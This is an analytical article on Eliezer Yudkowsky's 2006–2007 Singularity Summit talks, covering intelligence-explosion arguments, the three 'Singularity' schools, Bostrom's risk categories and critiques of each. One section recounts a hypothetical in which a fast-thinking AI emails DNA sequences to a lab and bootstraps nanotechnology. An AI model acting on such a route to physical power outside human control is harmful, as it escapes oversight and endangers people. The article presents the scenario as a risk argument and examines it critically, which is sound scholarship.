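# Eliezer Yudkowsky's Singularity Summit talks, 2006 to 2008

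## The Singularity Summits and Yudkowsky's part in them

The Singularity Summit was an annual public conference, held from 2006 to 2012, about the prospect of minds smarter than human ones. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (the Singularity Institute), a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), organized it. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the institute in 2000 and worked there as a research fellow. He spoke at the summits at Stanford in 2006 and in San Francisco in 2007. Publicity for the 2008 summit in San Jose also included his name, but he probably didn't give a talk there.

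### The institute and its research fellow

The institute was based in Palo Alto, California, and Tyler Emerson was its executive director in these years. In *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, Emerson (2007) listed its three long-term goals: research towards "safe advanced AI" (by which Emerson meant self-improving systems), public outreach such as the summit, and educating students who might enter the field.

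Yudkowsky had not always put safety first. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled that when he was younger he wanted to build AI at full speed and trusted that a Singularity would be too smart to go wrong. In late 2002 he reviewed his 1997 proposals, decided that they would have ended in disaster so far as they were coherent at all, and gave up his plan to write code before he understood the problem. He had already taken up Friendly AI, his term for a powerful AI designed so that its goals benefit humanity and continue to do so as it changes itself. By his own account, though, he had not really believed that failure was possible.

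The institute's website did not yet reflect this change of mind. In April 2006, the life-extension blog Fight Aging! published a post titled *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*. A reader commented on the post, quoting a page of the institute's site that still gave its mission as "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity", and asked why people who feared the event were working to hasten it. Emerson answered that some of the site was four or five years out of date, and that the aim was to find out whether Friendly AI was viable and to build it only if the research showed that it was. Asked about the odds, Emerson was not confident of either a good or a bad outcome.

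### Where the word came from

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, borrowed the term "singularity" from physics. Yudkowsky told the story in San Francisco, and Bailey (2007) reported it in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, for the magazine *Reason*. Vinge had trouble writing about any future that contained minds greater than ours, because we would be to them as ants are to us. He compared that future to a black hole, a singularity inside an event horizon, which is a boundary past which no outside observer can see.

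The date is less certain. Bailey says Vinge proposed the idea in the 1970s, while Grossman (2008), in *Will machines outsmart man?*, a *Guardian* report on the San Jose summit, says he started talking about it in the early 1980s. The organisers liked to quote a 1993 paper in which Vinge expected technology to create "entities with greater than human intelligence" and compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth.

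By 2006 the word had a second popular meaning. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had published *The Singularity Is Near* the year before, used it for a period of technological change so fast that it would transform human life irreversibly. Kurzweil's Singularity includes minds smarter than ours, but it is defined by the speed of change. The press release for the first summit, which Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded to a mailing list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, uses both meanings. It opens with a hypothetical "creation of superintelligence as technology accelerates" and gives Kurzweil's definition a paragraph later. Yudkowsky devoted one of his 2007 talks to distinguishing such meanings.

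### Stanford, May 2006

The first summit, which was free to attend, took place on Saturday 13 May 2006 in Stanford University's Memorial Auditorium. Kurzweil gave the keynote. The other speakers included the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, the novelist Cory Doctorow, and Sebastian Thrun, whose robot car had just won a $2 million race. The environmental writer Bill McKibben, a critic of the enterprise, appeared from Maine on a life-size 3D display.

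Accounts of who was behind the Stanford summit differ. Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program was the official host, and the Singularity Institute was one of six co-sponsors. When Fight Aging! called the institute the principal driving force, Emerson wrote in to say that this was only partly accurate and that the summit was "a Stanford event". A year later Emerson spoke of having created the summit, and the institute's 2008 publicity credited the summit's founding to Emerson, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. The two versions are broadly compatible if Stanford provided the venue and its name while the institute and its friends provided the initiative. The reported funding fits this reading. According to a comment beneath Yudkowsky's *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), a blog post announcing the third summit, the day at Stanford cost $110,000, and the institute and the sponsors paid all of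 it.

The usual attendance figure is more than 1,800, with another 1,000 people on a waiting list. It comes from a blog post that Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford* quotes and that Science and Reason's *Is the singularity near?* (2006) attributes to Kurzweil's publicist, who had an incentive to overstate it. Still, Yudkowsky had warned a month beforehand that seats were going fast, and a free Saturday event with Kurzweil and Hofstadter could plausibly fill a large hall next to Silicon Valley.

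### San Francisco, September 2007

In its second year the summit grew to two days, 8 and 9 September 2007, at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco. The institute now ran it openly as its own event, with the theme "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity" and Thiel as master of ceremonies. A $50 ticket covered both days, two lunches and a reception. Emerson wrote in the announcement that such events normally cost hundreds of dollars and that the institute had kept the price low to attract a large audience.

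The programme favoured working technologists more than Stanford's had. Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist, opened it. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, questioned whether progress was accelerating in all areas. Steve Omohundro, founder of Self-Aware Systems, spoke on the nature of self-improving AI, and Kurzweil joined by video link.

Attendance in 2007 is uncertain. Bailey, a reporter who was there, estimated "600 or so". The comment that gives the cost of the Stanford event also puts 2007 ticket income at $50,000, which would mean about 1,000 tickets at $50 each. These numbers could both be right, because a reporter's estimate covers the people in the hall at one time, while a ticket total includes people who came for only one day or not at all. The $50,000 is also a round figure. The evidence supports a range of 600 to 1,000, which is well below the attendance claimed for the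 Stanford event, which was free.

### San Jose, October 2008

The third summit, "Opportunity, Risk, Leadership", ran from nine to five on Saturday 25 October 2008 at the Montgomery Theater in San Jose. It was smaller by design, with a limit of 500 places according to Klein (2008) in *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)*. The Daily Grail's *Singularity Summit 2008* reports that all of them sold. Yudkowsky's blog post warned readers that registration would cost "actual money" this time, and noted that the new format had many speakers with short slots. Vinge opened the day in conversation with Bob Pisani of the financial news network CNBC. Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, argued that the chip industry could keep up its pace until at least 2020, and the science journalist John Horgan debated Kurzweil.

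### What Yudkowsky did at them

MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, the institute's archive of the conferences, holds four items for Yudkowsky from these years:

- 2006: a talk, "The Human Importance of the Intelligence Explosion".
- 2007: a talk, "Introducing the 'Singularity': Three Major Schools of Thought". Corwin (2007), in *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007*, places it on the first day, straight after Brooks.
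- 2007: a talk, "The Challenge of Friendly AI".
- 2007: a dialogue with Kurzweil, in which Christine Peterson of the Foresight Nanotech Institute and James Hughes of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies also took part.

Sources conflict on whether Yudkowsky spoke at the 2008 summit. The press release that Klein circulated in August lists him among twenty-one speakers, but he appears in none of the fifteen recordings from the day of the summit in MIRI's archive. The *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, an index that runs to 2011, does not list him for 2008 either.

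The archive is a decent guide to who spoke. It includes all seventeen speakers whom Emerson announced for 2007. For 2010, however, it omits a debate that appears in the *Comprehensive List*, which in turn omits a Yudkowsky item found in the archive. The two agree on every entry for 2008. Neither lists a recording for four people named in the August press release: Yudkowsky, Thiel, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the roboticist Ruzena Bajcsy.

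Three written accounts of the day add to the recordings. Wood (2008), in *The Singularity will go mainstream*, wrote up the highlights the next morning, Grossman covered the summit for the *Guardian*, and Modha (2008), in *Singularity Summit 2008*, gave a speaker's short account. Each omits people who certainly spoke, so any one of them is weak evidence that a missing person didn't speak, but together they are stronger. Of the seventeen people on the recordings, all but the AI researcher Eric Baum appear in at least one account. None of the four people without a recording appears in any of them. A talk by Yudkowsky from that stage would have had to go unrecorded and unmentioned in all three accounts.

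Yudkowsky may well have been in San Jose. LessWrong (2008), which now hosts his blog posts from the period, has a notice under his name, dated 23 October, for a dinner of blog readers near the theater on the evening of the summit. But *San Jose Meetup, Sat 10/25 @ 7:30pm* seems to have been written by someone else (the organiser mentions jet lag and a phone that will not work in San Jose), and it doesn't mention Yudkowsky speaking, or even coming. He could also have spoken at the separate Emerging Tech Workshop, which the Foresight Nanotech Institute (2008), a partner in the summit, advertised without naming any speakers.

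Most likely, then, the organisers announced Yudkowsky in August but he gave no talk on the main stage in October. He may still have joined a panel, given a brief introduction or spoken at the workshop without being recorded, and there is no evidence about why the plan changed. The programme handed out on the day, or a list of the workshop's speakers, would settle most of these questions. No text or recording of him speaking in San Jose has been found, so his known summit arguments from this period are from 2006 and 2007.

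### Why the institute ran summits

In the 2007 announcement, Emerson said that only a small group of scientists knew the central issues, and that there was a "crucial window of opportunity" in which a little effort could still influence how advanced AI turned out. This was why admission was free at Stanford and only $50 in San Francisco.

Emerson's 2006 replies on Fight Aging! suggest a more practical reason. Emerson wrote that one way to learn whether Friendly AI could work was to build the contacts, awareness and legitimacy needed to hire and fund gifted researchers, and complained that the problem had too little funding and too few well-informed people studying it. Sharing a stage with Stanford, Google and MIT could supply some legitimacy. Thiel, the most valuable contact, was already a patron, and Emerson was keen to point out that Yudkowsky's work had helped win him over.

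By these measures the results were mixed. In the 2008 post, Yudkowsky called the past summits media successes but not fundraising successes. The Singularity Institute (2009) later cited coverage on the front page of the *San Francisco Chronicle*. The known figures support his view of the fundraising, at least for ticket sales. Tickets brought in nothing in 2006, against costs of $110,000, and $50,000 in 2007, against costs that the same commenter took to be higher than in 2006. The San Jose summit was an attempt to fix this. It had fewer seats and charged more than a token fee, and donors, including Thiel, promised two dollars for every dollar that registrations brought in. But an event for 500 paying guests could reach fewer people than a free one for 1,800, which made it less suited to the purpose that Emerson had announced the year before.

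### The surviving record

Much of what the speakers said survives. MIRI's archive has audio and a transcript for each of Yudkowsky's four items, and his 2006 talk is the only one from that year with a transcript there. Volunteers transcribed some of the talks early. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, posted Drew Reynolds's transcript of his 2007 talk within two months of giving it, and IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007) credits a People Database Project with transcribing Bostrom's Stanford talk. Video of Yudkowsky's 2006 talk was online by April 2007. The San Jose videos were not available until February 2009, when Modha (2009) announced them in *Videos from Singularity Summit 2008*.

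The written accounts are easier to consult than the recordings, but they vary in quality. For 2006, Barry (2007), in *The Explosion of Intelligence*, quotes a paragraph as part of the speech. It is compact and formal, with the full title of a 1965 paper in the middle, and reads more like an abstract Yudkowsky wrote beforehand than speech, so it is good evidence of his argument but not of his wording. Barry also summarizes the video, including points the paragraph leaves out.

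The talk on the three schools is the best documented in print. Bailey and Corwin both heard it and wrote separate accounts within two weeks. They agree on its outline, although Corwin adds a good deal of personal opinion. The Friendly AI talk received much less coverage. Corwin, who describes only the Saturday session, does not mention the talk, and Bailey gives it two sentences, about the values that ancient Greeks might have built into a machine.

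## The 2006 talk: why intelligence matters

In his Stanford talk, "The Human Importance of the Intelligence Explosion", Yudkowsky argued that people misjudge AI because they misjudge intelligence. In an intelligence explosion, minds able to improve intelligence use each gain to make further gains. According to the press release, he was to address how to shape such an event for humanity's benefit, but most of what Barry reports is about why it would matter.

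This account is based on Barry's blog post, not the archived transcript. It draws on Yudkowsky's own writings from 2006 onwards to fill in the reasoning behind each step.

### The argument

In outline it runs as follows:

1. People underrate intelligence because the only other minds in their social world are human.
2. On a scale that starts with the lowest life forms, the whole human range is quite small.
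3. The rise of human general intelligence transformed the world.
4. A sufficiently intelligent AI could redesign itself to be smarter and then, being smarter, do it again. The statistician I. J. Good described this feedback in 1965.
5. The result could reshape the universe more than everything people have done so far, so it falls to the present generation to shape it.

The last step also assumes that the event will come fairly soon and that people can influence it. Yudkowsky stated both assumptions in 2007, in a five-minute talk introducing the Singularity that he wrote for a separate, small conference. He expected technologies that improve on human intelligence "sometime in the next few decades", and thought extra effort could have a huge effect because almost nobody was working on the problem. He was more guarded about dates in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*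 (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010), which said that nobody could have much confidence in human-level AI within a few decades, but that nobody could rule it out either. That possibility is enough for the conclusion if the stakes are as high as he believed. In a news story before the summit, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, he said the outcome could be "very, very good if we get it right" and just as bad if we don't.

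### What counts as intelligence

Yudkowsky used "general intelligence" to mean the capacity to handle a very wide range of mental tasks, which all human cultures share and other species lack. He did not mean book learning or whatever separates a professor from everyone else. He explained the difference in a draft chapter, dated three months after the summit, for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this pattern with a single number called *g*. But *g* describes differences between people, which Yudkowsky (2006) compared to "millimeter height differences among a species of giants".

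Yudkowsky thought the wrong picture of intelligence led people to expect too little of AI. *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay on MIRI's site, describes the image that the word brings to many minds: a chess grandmaster who can't get a date. Someone with that image will say that success takes more than intelligence, or that intelligence is no match for a gun. In the five-minute introduction, Yudkowsky answered that social skills "reside in the brain, not the kidneys". Guns, too, are a product of human intelligence. In the draft chapter he added that few chief executives are chimpanzees. An AI that surpassed us in general intelligence might therefore be better than us at persuasion and long-term strategy as well as at mathematics. The summit's printed programme, as quoted by Science and Reason, also counted social skills among the fields in which a superintelligence would far exceed the best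 human minds.

The remark about kidneys is a good joke but an incomplete argument, because hunger and fear are also in the brain and nobody calls them intelligence. Yudkowsky needed to show that a machine could learn social skill much as it learns chess. Chatbots are better evidence for this than anatomy. The early ones conversed fluently while still making mistakes in simple arithmetic, which is nearly the opposite of having only book smarts.

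### Good's machine

The feedback argument comes from Good's paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", as quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

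Good's conclusion follows largely from his definition, since a machine that beats everyone at everything intellectual also beats them at designing machines. Yudkowsky's version starts with a much smaller advance. In the 2007 introduction he said that improving intelligence "even a little" makes the process accelerate, and compared it to a pen balanced on one end, which falls the rest of the way once it tilts. In his first example, people with brain-computer interfaces that made them smarter would design better interfaces, and the users of those would design better ones still. He saw an AI rewriting its own source code as the purest case of the same process.

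Neither version establishes that the gains keep coming. Suppose each redesign yields half the improvement of the one before. The total is then 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds twice the first gain, and the process fizzles out with every machine having dutifully designed a better one. If each gain is instead 10% larger than the last, the total grows without limit. Good's reasoning is compatible with both. Yudkowsky and colleagues conceded in 2010 that an AI might find the easiest improvements first and face diminishing returns, though they expected progress to be fast all the same. Three years later Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called the returns on reinvested intelligence the key issue, and noted that very few people had tried to treat Good's thesis formally. (How fast the feedback would run became the subject of his long dispute with the economist Robin Hanson.)

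Good also wrote that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, a conclusion Yudkowsky did not adopt. By 2006 Yudkowsky had given up his wish to build AI at full speed, and in the talk he asked his audience to shape the intelligence explosion rather than hurry it.

### From email to nanotechnology

The 2007 introduction gives a short scenario of how a mind inside a computer could affect the physical world. An AI that thinks enormously faster than a human solves protein folding, the problem of how a chain of amino acids takes its three-dimensional shape. It emails DNA sequences to a commercial laboratory, which makes the proteins and sends them back by courier. The proteins assemble themselves into a biological machine that builds another machine, which builds another, and within days the AI has molecular nanotechnology.

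AI has since done much of the first step. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of many proteins from their sequences about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, a pioneer of computational protein design. Researchers now use AI to design proteins that bind to chosen targets.

Protein folding was a good example for Yudkowsky to choose, but events happened in a different order from his scenario. A specialized program made the breakthrough on folding, long before any AI thought faster than people about everything, and self-building nanotechnology did not follow within days. Predicting the shape of an existing protein is much easier than designing a set of proteins that will assemble into a working factory. The scenario depends mostly on that harder step, and the only support he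 gave for it in the introduction was the speed of the AI's thought.

### Whether minds fit on one scale

When Yudkowsky lectured on the intelligence explosion, he often drew a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein on it. The two humans were very close together near the left end, and the line extended far to the right. Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at the 2006 summit and objected that Einstein belonged far to the right. Yudkowsky, who had admired Hofstadter since childhood, was speechless. In a later essay, *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences, he attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap, since he had grown up on science fiction in which planet-sized computers occupied the right end of the line.

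He also argued that the line measures distance between brain designs, and that all humans have the same brain parts, including a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. But chimpanzees have those parts too, so the list can't explain why the chimpanzee should be so much further from the village idiot than Einstein is. A small difference in design can also make a large difference in what a brain achieves. If the line measures achievement in physics, Hofstadter was right, because almost everyone is much closer to the chimpanzee than to Einstein.

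Other critics doubt that there is a single line. Conscious Entities' *It's not Intelligence* (2016) criticized the writer Sam Harris, who makes a similar case about AI, for treating intelligence as an unproblematic universal measure. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Seq Rerun My Childhood Role Model* argued that the ranges of different species overlap, because people with the most severe intellectual disabilities may be able to do less than an average chimpanzee.

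These objections weaken the picture of a single scale of intelligence more than the argument for a feedback loop. The loop needs a machine that is good at designing AI, even if it is poor at many other things. But without a single scale, the argument no longer suggests that a machine that surpasses a chimpanzee will surpass Einstein almost immediately afterward.

### Minds or culture

Yudkowsky credited human intelligence with everything from agriculture to nuclear weapons, and described it all as a side effect of a jump tens of thousands of years ago. The dates are a problem for this explanation, because by his own account the human brain has hardly changed in the last ten thousand years, roughly the whole history of farming, cities and science. For most of the time before that, people with much the same brains lived as hunter-gatherers. Over the whole period, the stock of knowledge that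 each generation could learn from the last grew, and so did the number of people adding to it.

The LessWrong commenter bob unwin9 applied this point to the diagram. Einstein and the village idiot both learned to speak, and to read other people's intentions, without formal teaching. Deliberate reasoning varies more between people, and the best reasoners may owe much of their skill to methods their culture developed over a long time.

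Yudkowsky took up the problem in his 2013 work. The outline in the announcement, *New report*, includes the question of how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from individual humans being smarter, and how much from a one-time leap our ancestors made when they became able to accumulate knowledge.

Intelligence and culture both have to get some credit, because chimpanzees have had as much time as we have and have not developed science. But the more credit culture deserves, the less we can infer from human history about what a single very clever machine would do. This is only limited reassurance, because a machine that learns from books and the internet starts with most of our accumulated knowledge, and thousands of copies of it can pool what they learn faster than people can. The culture objection therefore makes Yudkowsky's scenario of a lone AI with an email account less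 plausible, but it makes a large population of cooperating AIs more plausible.

### How long machines take to cross the human range

If the human range is a small dot on the scale, one might expect AI to pass through it quickly. The research group AI Impacts (2020) has compiled a list of evidence on this from individual tasks, and a later version adds the video game StarCraft.

| Task | Starting level | Level reached | Time taken |
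|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Superhuman | About 50 years |
| Go | Beginner | Superhuman | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| Image classification | Untrained human | Trained human | 3 years |

The history of Go programs fits poorly with the idea that the human range is a small dot. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, programs could beat human beginners by 1987 at the latest, less than 19 years after programmers first attempted the game in 1968. They didn't reach the level of the world's best player until 2017, about 30 years later. Image classification fits the idea better. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) measured how often the right label was among a program's five guesses about a picture, and found that programs took over 14 years to match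 an untrained person but only three more to match a trained one.

In more recent cases, AI has passed human performance quickly. ConceptARC is a set of visual puzzles that test simple abstract ideas. In 2023 people scored at least 91% in every category, while GPT-4 and the other models tested scored 60% in most, according to the Wikipedia article *Progress in artificial intelligence*. By 2025 models were scoring above 77%, compared with 73% for people. The drop in the human score suggests that the two studies graded answers differently, so the models probably gained less ground than a direct comparison would show. Progress in mathematics is clearer. In 2021 language models still failed many primary-school word problems. Four years later, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI has since moved on to research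 mathematics.

If AI crosses the human range quickly, that doesn't prove the range is narrow, because the time taken also depends on how fast AI improves, and developers now have far more money and computing power than the chess programmers of the 1960s did. The tasks also vary. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project on the same question, had difficulty with some tasks because researchers test programs only against experts, which leaves no record of when the programs passed the average person.

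Yudkowsky could fairly answer that Go players differ because of years of practice, and that his diagram was about whole minds. But then the diagram can't be used to forecast any particular skill, and AI has so far acquired skills unevenly.

Yudkowsky's view that intelligence could go beyond Einstein's was better supported. He and his colleagues suggested in 2010 that humans are the "first and possibly dumbest species" able to build a technological civilization, since one would arise as soon as any species was intelligent enough to build it. The game-playing programs also kept improving after they surpassed the best human players. The version of AlphaGo that beat the top-ranked player in May 2017 lost 89 games out of 100 to its successor that October.

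### Bostrom's talk on the same day

Nick Bostrom also spoke about dangerous AI at Stanford, but he started from danger in general. The organisers had asked whether superintelligence might help reduce other dangers, such as war fought with nanotechnology. In the talk that IEET published, Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect, how badly, and how probably. An existential risk is the extreme case, which would either wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduce what it could become.

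He divided these risks into bangs (sudden extinction), crunches (humanity survives but never develops further), shrieks (it develops only in some narrow and undesirable form) and whimpers (a flourishing civilization slowly loses what it valued). "Badly programmed superintelligence" was second on his list of bangs, between nanotechnological weapons and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. He also listed a flawed superintelligence among the shrieks.

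Yudkowsky proposed a way AI could become enormously powerful, and Bostrom argued that even a small chance of it going wrong mattered, because the loss would include the whole future. Bostrom also relied less on the feedback loop. He said a rapid take-off made the danger easier to see but a slower one could also be a threat, so someone who rejected Good's argument could still accept Bostrom's.

Bostrom's risk estimates were weak, and he admitted it. He cited figures of 30% over 500 years, 50% over a century and, from his own earlier paper, 25%, then said that all of them were more or less "grabbed from a hat" and that people who believe the risk is high are more likely to write books about it. His psychological evidence was stronger. In one experiment, people offered on average $80 to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Bostrom suspected that a similar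 insensitivity to scale explained why so few people studied human extinction. He was much less sure than Yudkowsky about what to do. He suggested Friendly AI research, disease surveillance and asteroid mapping, but said he didn't know whether these were the best things to try.

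## The 2007 talk on three meanings of the Singularity

In his first talk in San Francisco, "Introducing the 'Singularity': Three Major Schools of Thought", Yudkowsky argued that people were using "Singularity" for three different claims. Some meant that technological change speeds up, others that smarter minds would make the future different in kind, and others that intelligence would build on itself. Corwin (2007) recalls in *More on the Singularity Summit 2007* that Yudkowsky ended by begging the audience, "for the love of cute kittens", to define the term if they used it at all.

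Three weeks after the talk, on 30 September 2007, Yudkowsky (2007) set out the same scheme in "Three Major Singularity Schools", a short post on the institute's blog. Later writers cite the post rather than the talk.

### The three schools

Yudkowsky gave each school a core claim, which is fairly modest, and a strong claim, which is not.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
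|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so we can predict fairly precisely when AI and other technologies will arrive | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Human brains produced all progress so far; technology will soon improve on them, and the future will then be different in kind | Only an equally smart mind could predict a superhuman one, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
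| Intelligence explosion | Minds smarter than any human could use their intelligence to improve intelligence further, which makes a positive feedback loop | The loop goes "FOOM": each improvement triggers more than one other, and the process runs rapidly to superintelligence | I. J. Good and Yudkowsky himself |

Smart, a futurist, had spoken at Stanford the year before, and Toffler wrote the 1970 bestseller *Future Shock*.

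The reports of the talk match this scheme, with small differences. Yudkowsky seems to have called the strong claims "bold" in the talk, since both Corwin and Orban (2007), in *Liveblogging the Singularity Summit 2007*, use that word. Corwin also describes the first school as holding that the future is "linear" and finds the idea mostly absurd. In the post, the school's central claim is that change isn't linear, although people's intuitions are.

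Some of the talk is not in the post. Yudkowsky showed a slide of a brain beside the inventions brains have produced, and told the audience to pay attention to cognitive enhancement rather than futures with blinking lights. The post contains a worked example about the year 2099 and a fourth meaning of "Singularity", neither of which appears in the accounts by Bailey, Corwin or Orban.

### Why the strong claims conflict

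The core claims are compatible. If technology speeds up, machines or brain implants that improve on human intelligence will arrive sooner. Once they exist, they could help create still smarter minds, and a world containing them would be strange. Bailey reports that Yudkowsky said the schools support each other but don't imply or require each other. Someone can reject one and keep the other two.

The strong claims conflict, and Yudkowsky's example was a forecast for 2099 based on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. From 2007 to 2099 there would be 46 doublings, which multiplies the number by about 70 trillion. If the forecaster also expects AI to surpass humans around 2030, the best chip designers would not be human for the last seventy years of the forecast. The two-year doubling reflects how fast human engineers and their factories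 work, and there is no reason to expect much smarter engineers to keep to it. So the forecast contradicts the strong claim of the intelligence explosion. It also contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, which holds that nobody can describe a world shaped by superhuman minds.

The two strong claims that the 2099 forecaster contradicts also conflict with each other, although the post doesn't state this explicitly. Yudkowsky's FOOM is a prediction that smarter-than-human minds will improve themselves quickly until they reach physical limits. He could not know that if their future were absolutely unpredictable.

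Yudkowsky complained about people who mash the schools into "Singularity paste". This lets a speaker defend the modest claim when challenged and return to the bold one afterwards. Separating the modest and bold claims also protects the schools from bad criticism. According to Orban's notes, an objection to the bold version of accelerating change may not apply to its core claim.

### Apocalyptism and the rule about premises

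A fourth meaning, which Yudkowsky called apocalyptism, annoyed him more than the blending of the other three. This was the rumour that some crazy nerds expect a huge, unspecified nerdy event, and that the whole thing is a "geek religion". He thought people reinvented it after reading a blog post about a newspaper article.

Yudkowsky rejected other definitions because they lacked separate premises and conclusions. His example came from an old FAQ of the Extropians, a 1990s futurist movement. The FAQ defined the Singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it slows down. He asked what made that moment interesting apart from its definition, and what would follow from it.

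The rule is a good one, but the Extropian idea can be made to satisfy it. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, starts from the premise that there may be only a finite amount of useful knowledge to find, and that discovery gets harder as it runs out. If *X* is what we know, *K* is everything knowable and *r* is a constant, knowledge could grow at the rate *r*(*K* − *X*)*X*. Growth is then nearly exponential at first, fastest when half of what is knowable is known, and slow afterwards. On this model, civilization passes from primitive to finished technology in a historically very short time. This thesis has an internal argument, and none of the three schools contains it.

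### The arithmetic of FOOM

Yudkowsky compared FOOM to a nuclear chain reaction. In FOOM, each improvement triggers an average of *k* further improvements of similar size, where *k* is greater than 1, so one initial improvement leads to a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ and so on.

If *k* is 0.9, the total approaches 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 times the first improvement, and stops there. If *k* is 1.1, the fiftieth round of further improvements is by itself about 117 times the size of the first improvement, and the running total is about 1,280 times. A small difference in *k* therefore decides whether there is an explosion at all. (The first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, ran with a *k* of about 1.0006.)

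But even at 0.9, if human researchers kept working, each improvement they made would set off nine more, so progress would be ten times what they could manage alone. The post has no name for this kind of large acceleration without FOOM.

The value of *k* also doesn't determine how long a round takes. In the talk, Yudkowsky compared the speed of brains with that of computers and imagined a mind sped up a million times. Such a mind would do a year's thinking in about 31 seconds, so fifty rounds that each needed a year of thought would take about 26 minutes. If each round also needed a week of physical testing, fifty rounds would take nearly a year, and the mind would wait the equivalent of 19,000 years for each result. The speed of an intelligence explosion may therefore depend more on laboratories and chip factories than on thought.

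In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines of human intelligence design ever faster processors. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and the infinite series takes four years in total, ignoring physical limits. Chalmers quotes this argument from an article that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. The argument adds a feedback loop to a hardware trend, which closely resembles the mixing of schools that annoyed Yudkowsky in 2007, by which time he had marked the article obsolete.

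### Whether change is accelerating

At the same summit, Google's Peter Norvig argued that much of the world shows no acceleration. According to Bailey, Norvig said that global GDP had grown at a steady 1.6% a year over the past century, and that average life expectancy was not accelerating either. Kurzweil replied that his projections were mostly about information technology, and that GDP doesn't capture improvements in quality. An Apple II with 48 kilobytes of memory cost $2,275 in 1977, or about $7,800 in 2007 dollars, while a new and far better iMac cost $1,149.

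The GDP figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because steady percentage growth is already exponential. At 1.6% a year, output doubles every 44 years, so it grows by more in each generation than in the one before. That fits the core claim, and even the smooth curves of the strong one. Life expectancy is a harder case for Kurzweil. His reply also weakens his claim by narrowing it from technology in general to computing. If computers improve enormously while lifespans and incomes keep rising as slowly as before, we can't use a curve for computers to predict when human life will be transformed.

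*Google and Continuous Improvement* (2007) reports that Norvig also searched Google Scholar for AI papers containing the words "unlike previous" and found that claims of novelty looked much the same from 1968 onwards. He took this as a sign that no major discovery was close, but deep learning took off about five years later. Researchers have to say their work is new to get it published, in good decades and bad ones, so the search probably measured authors' habits.

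According to the online post *Is technological change accelerating?*, Yudkowsky told a Singularity Summit audience that he was agnostic about whether technological change was accelerating. In the 2007 talk, he gave a reason to distrust hardware curves for predicting when AI will arrive. He cited Geordie Rose of the computer company D-Wave for the claim that 2007 algorithms on 1977 hardware beat 1977 algorithms on 2007 hardware. A software breakthrough could therefore bring AI much sooner than the hardware trend suggests, and the lack of one could delay it. Asked about this afterwards, he said that a billion operations per second might be enough for an intelligence explosion, but that writing the program for a machine that slow would take another hundred years of science.

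### Predicting a better chess player

The strong event-horizon claim rests on a chess example, in which you would have to play as well as IBM's program Deep Blue to know where it would move. That is true of its moves, but you can predict the likely result of a game without playing that well. Chess ratings rely on this. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points, and anyone can make that forecast without understanding the moves. Yudkowsky made the same argument in blog posts the following year.

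So "absolutely unpredictable" is too strong. But we can forecast the chess result because we know what Deep Blue is trying to do. If we did not know a superhuman mind's goals, we could expect it to achieve them but would have no idea what the result would be. This is a large part of why Yudkowsky cared so much about Friendly AI. The objection does not affect the core claim that the future would be different in kind.

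### A period or an event

The roboticist Rodney Brooks called his talk "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event". According to Corwin, he expected certain kinds of computing to spread gradually through society. He also warned against imagining an advanced AI in today's world, because the world will have changed by the time one exists. Parisians watching the first hot-air balloons in 1783 could not have thought about aircraft noise, and many people may have neural implants by the time AI is powerful. He thought building such an AI by accident was about as likely as building a 747 in your back yard. Norvig also preferred to call the Singularity a period.

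This contradicts FOOM but none of the core claims, since an accelerating or very strange future can take decades to arrive. The remark about the 747 is irrelevant, however, because Yudkowsky expected people to build the first self-improving AI on purpose.

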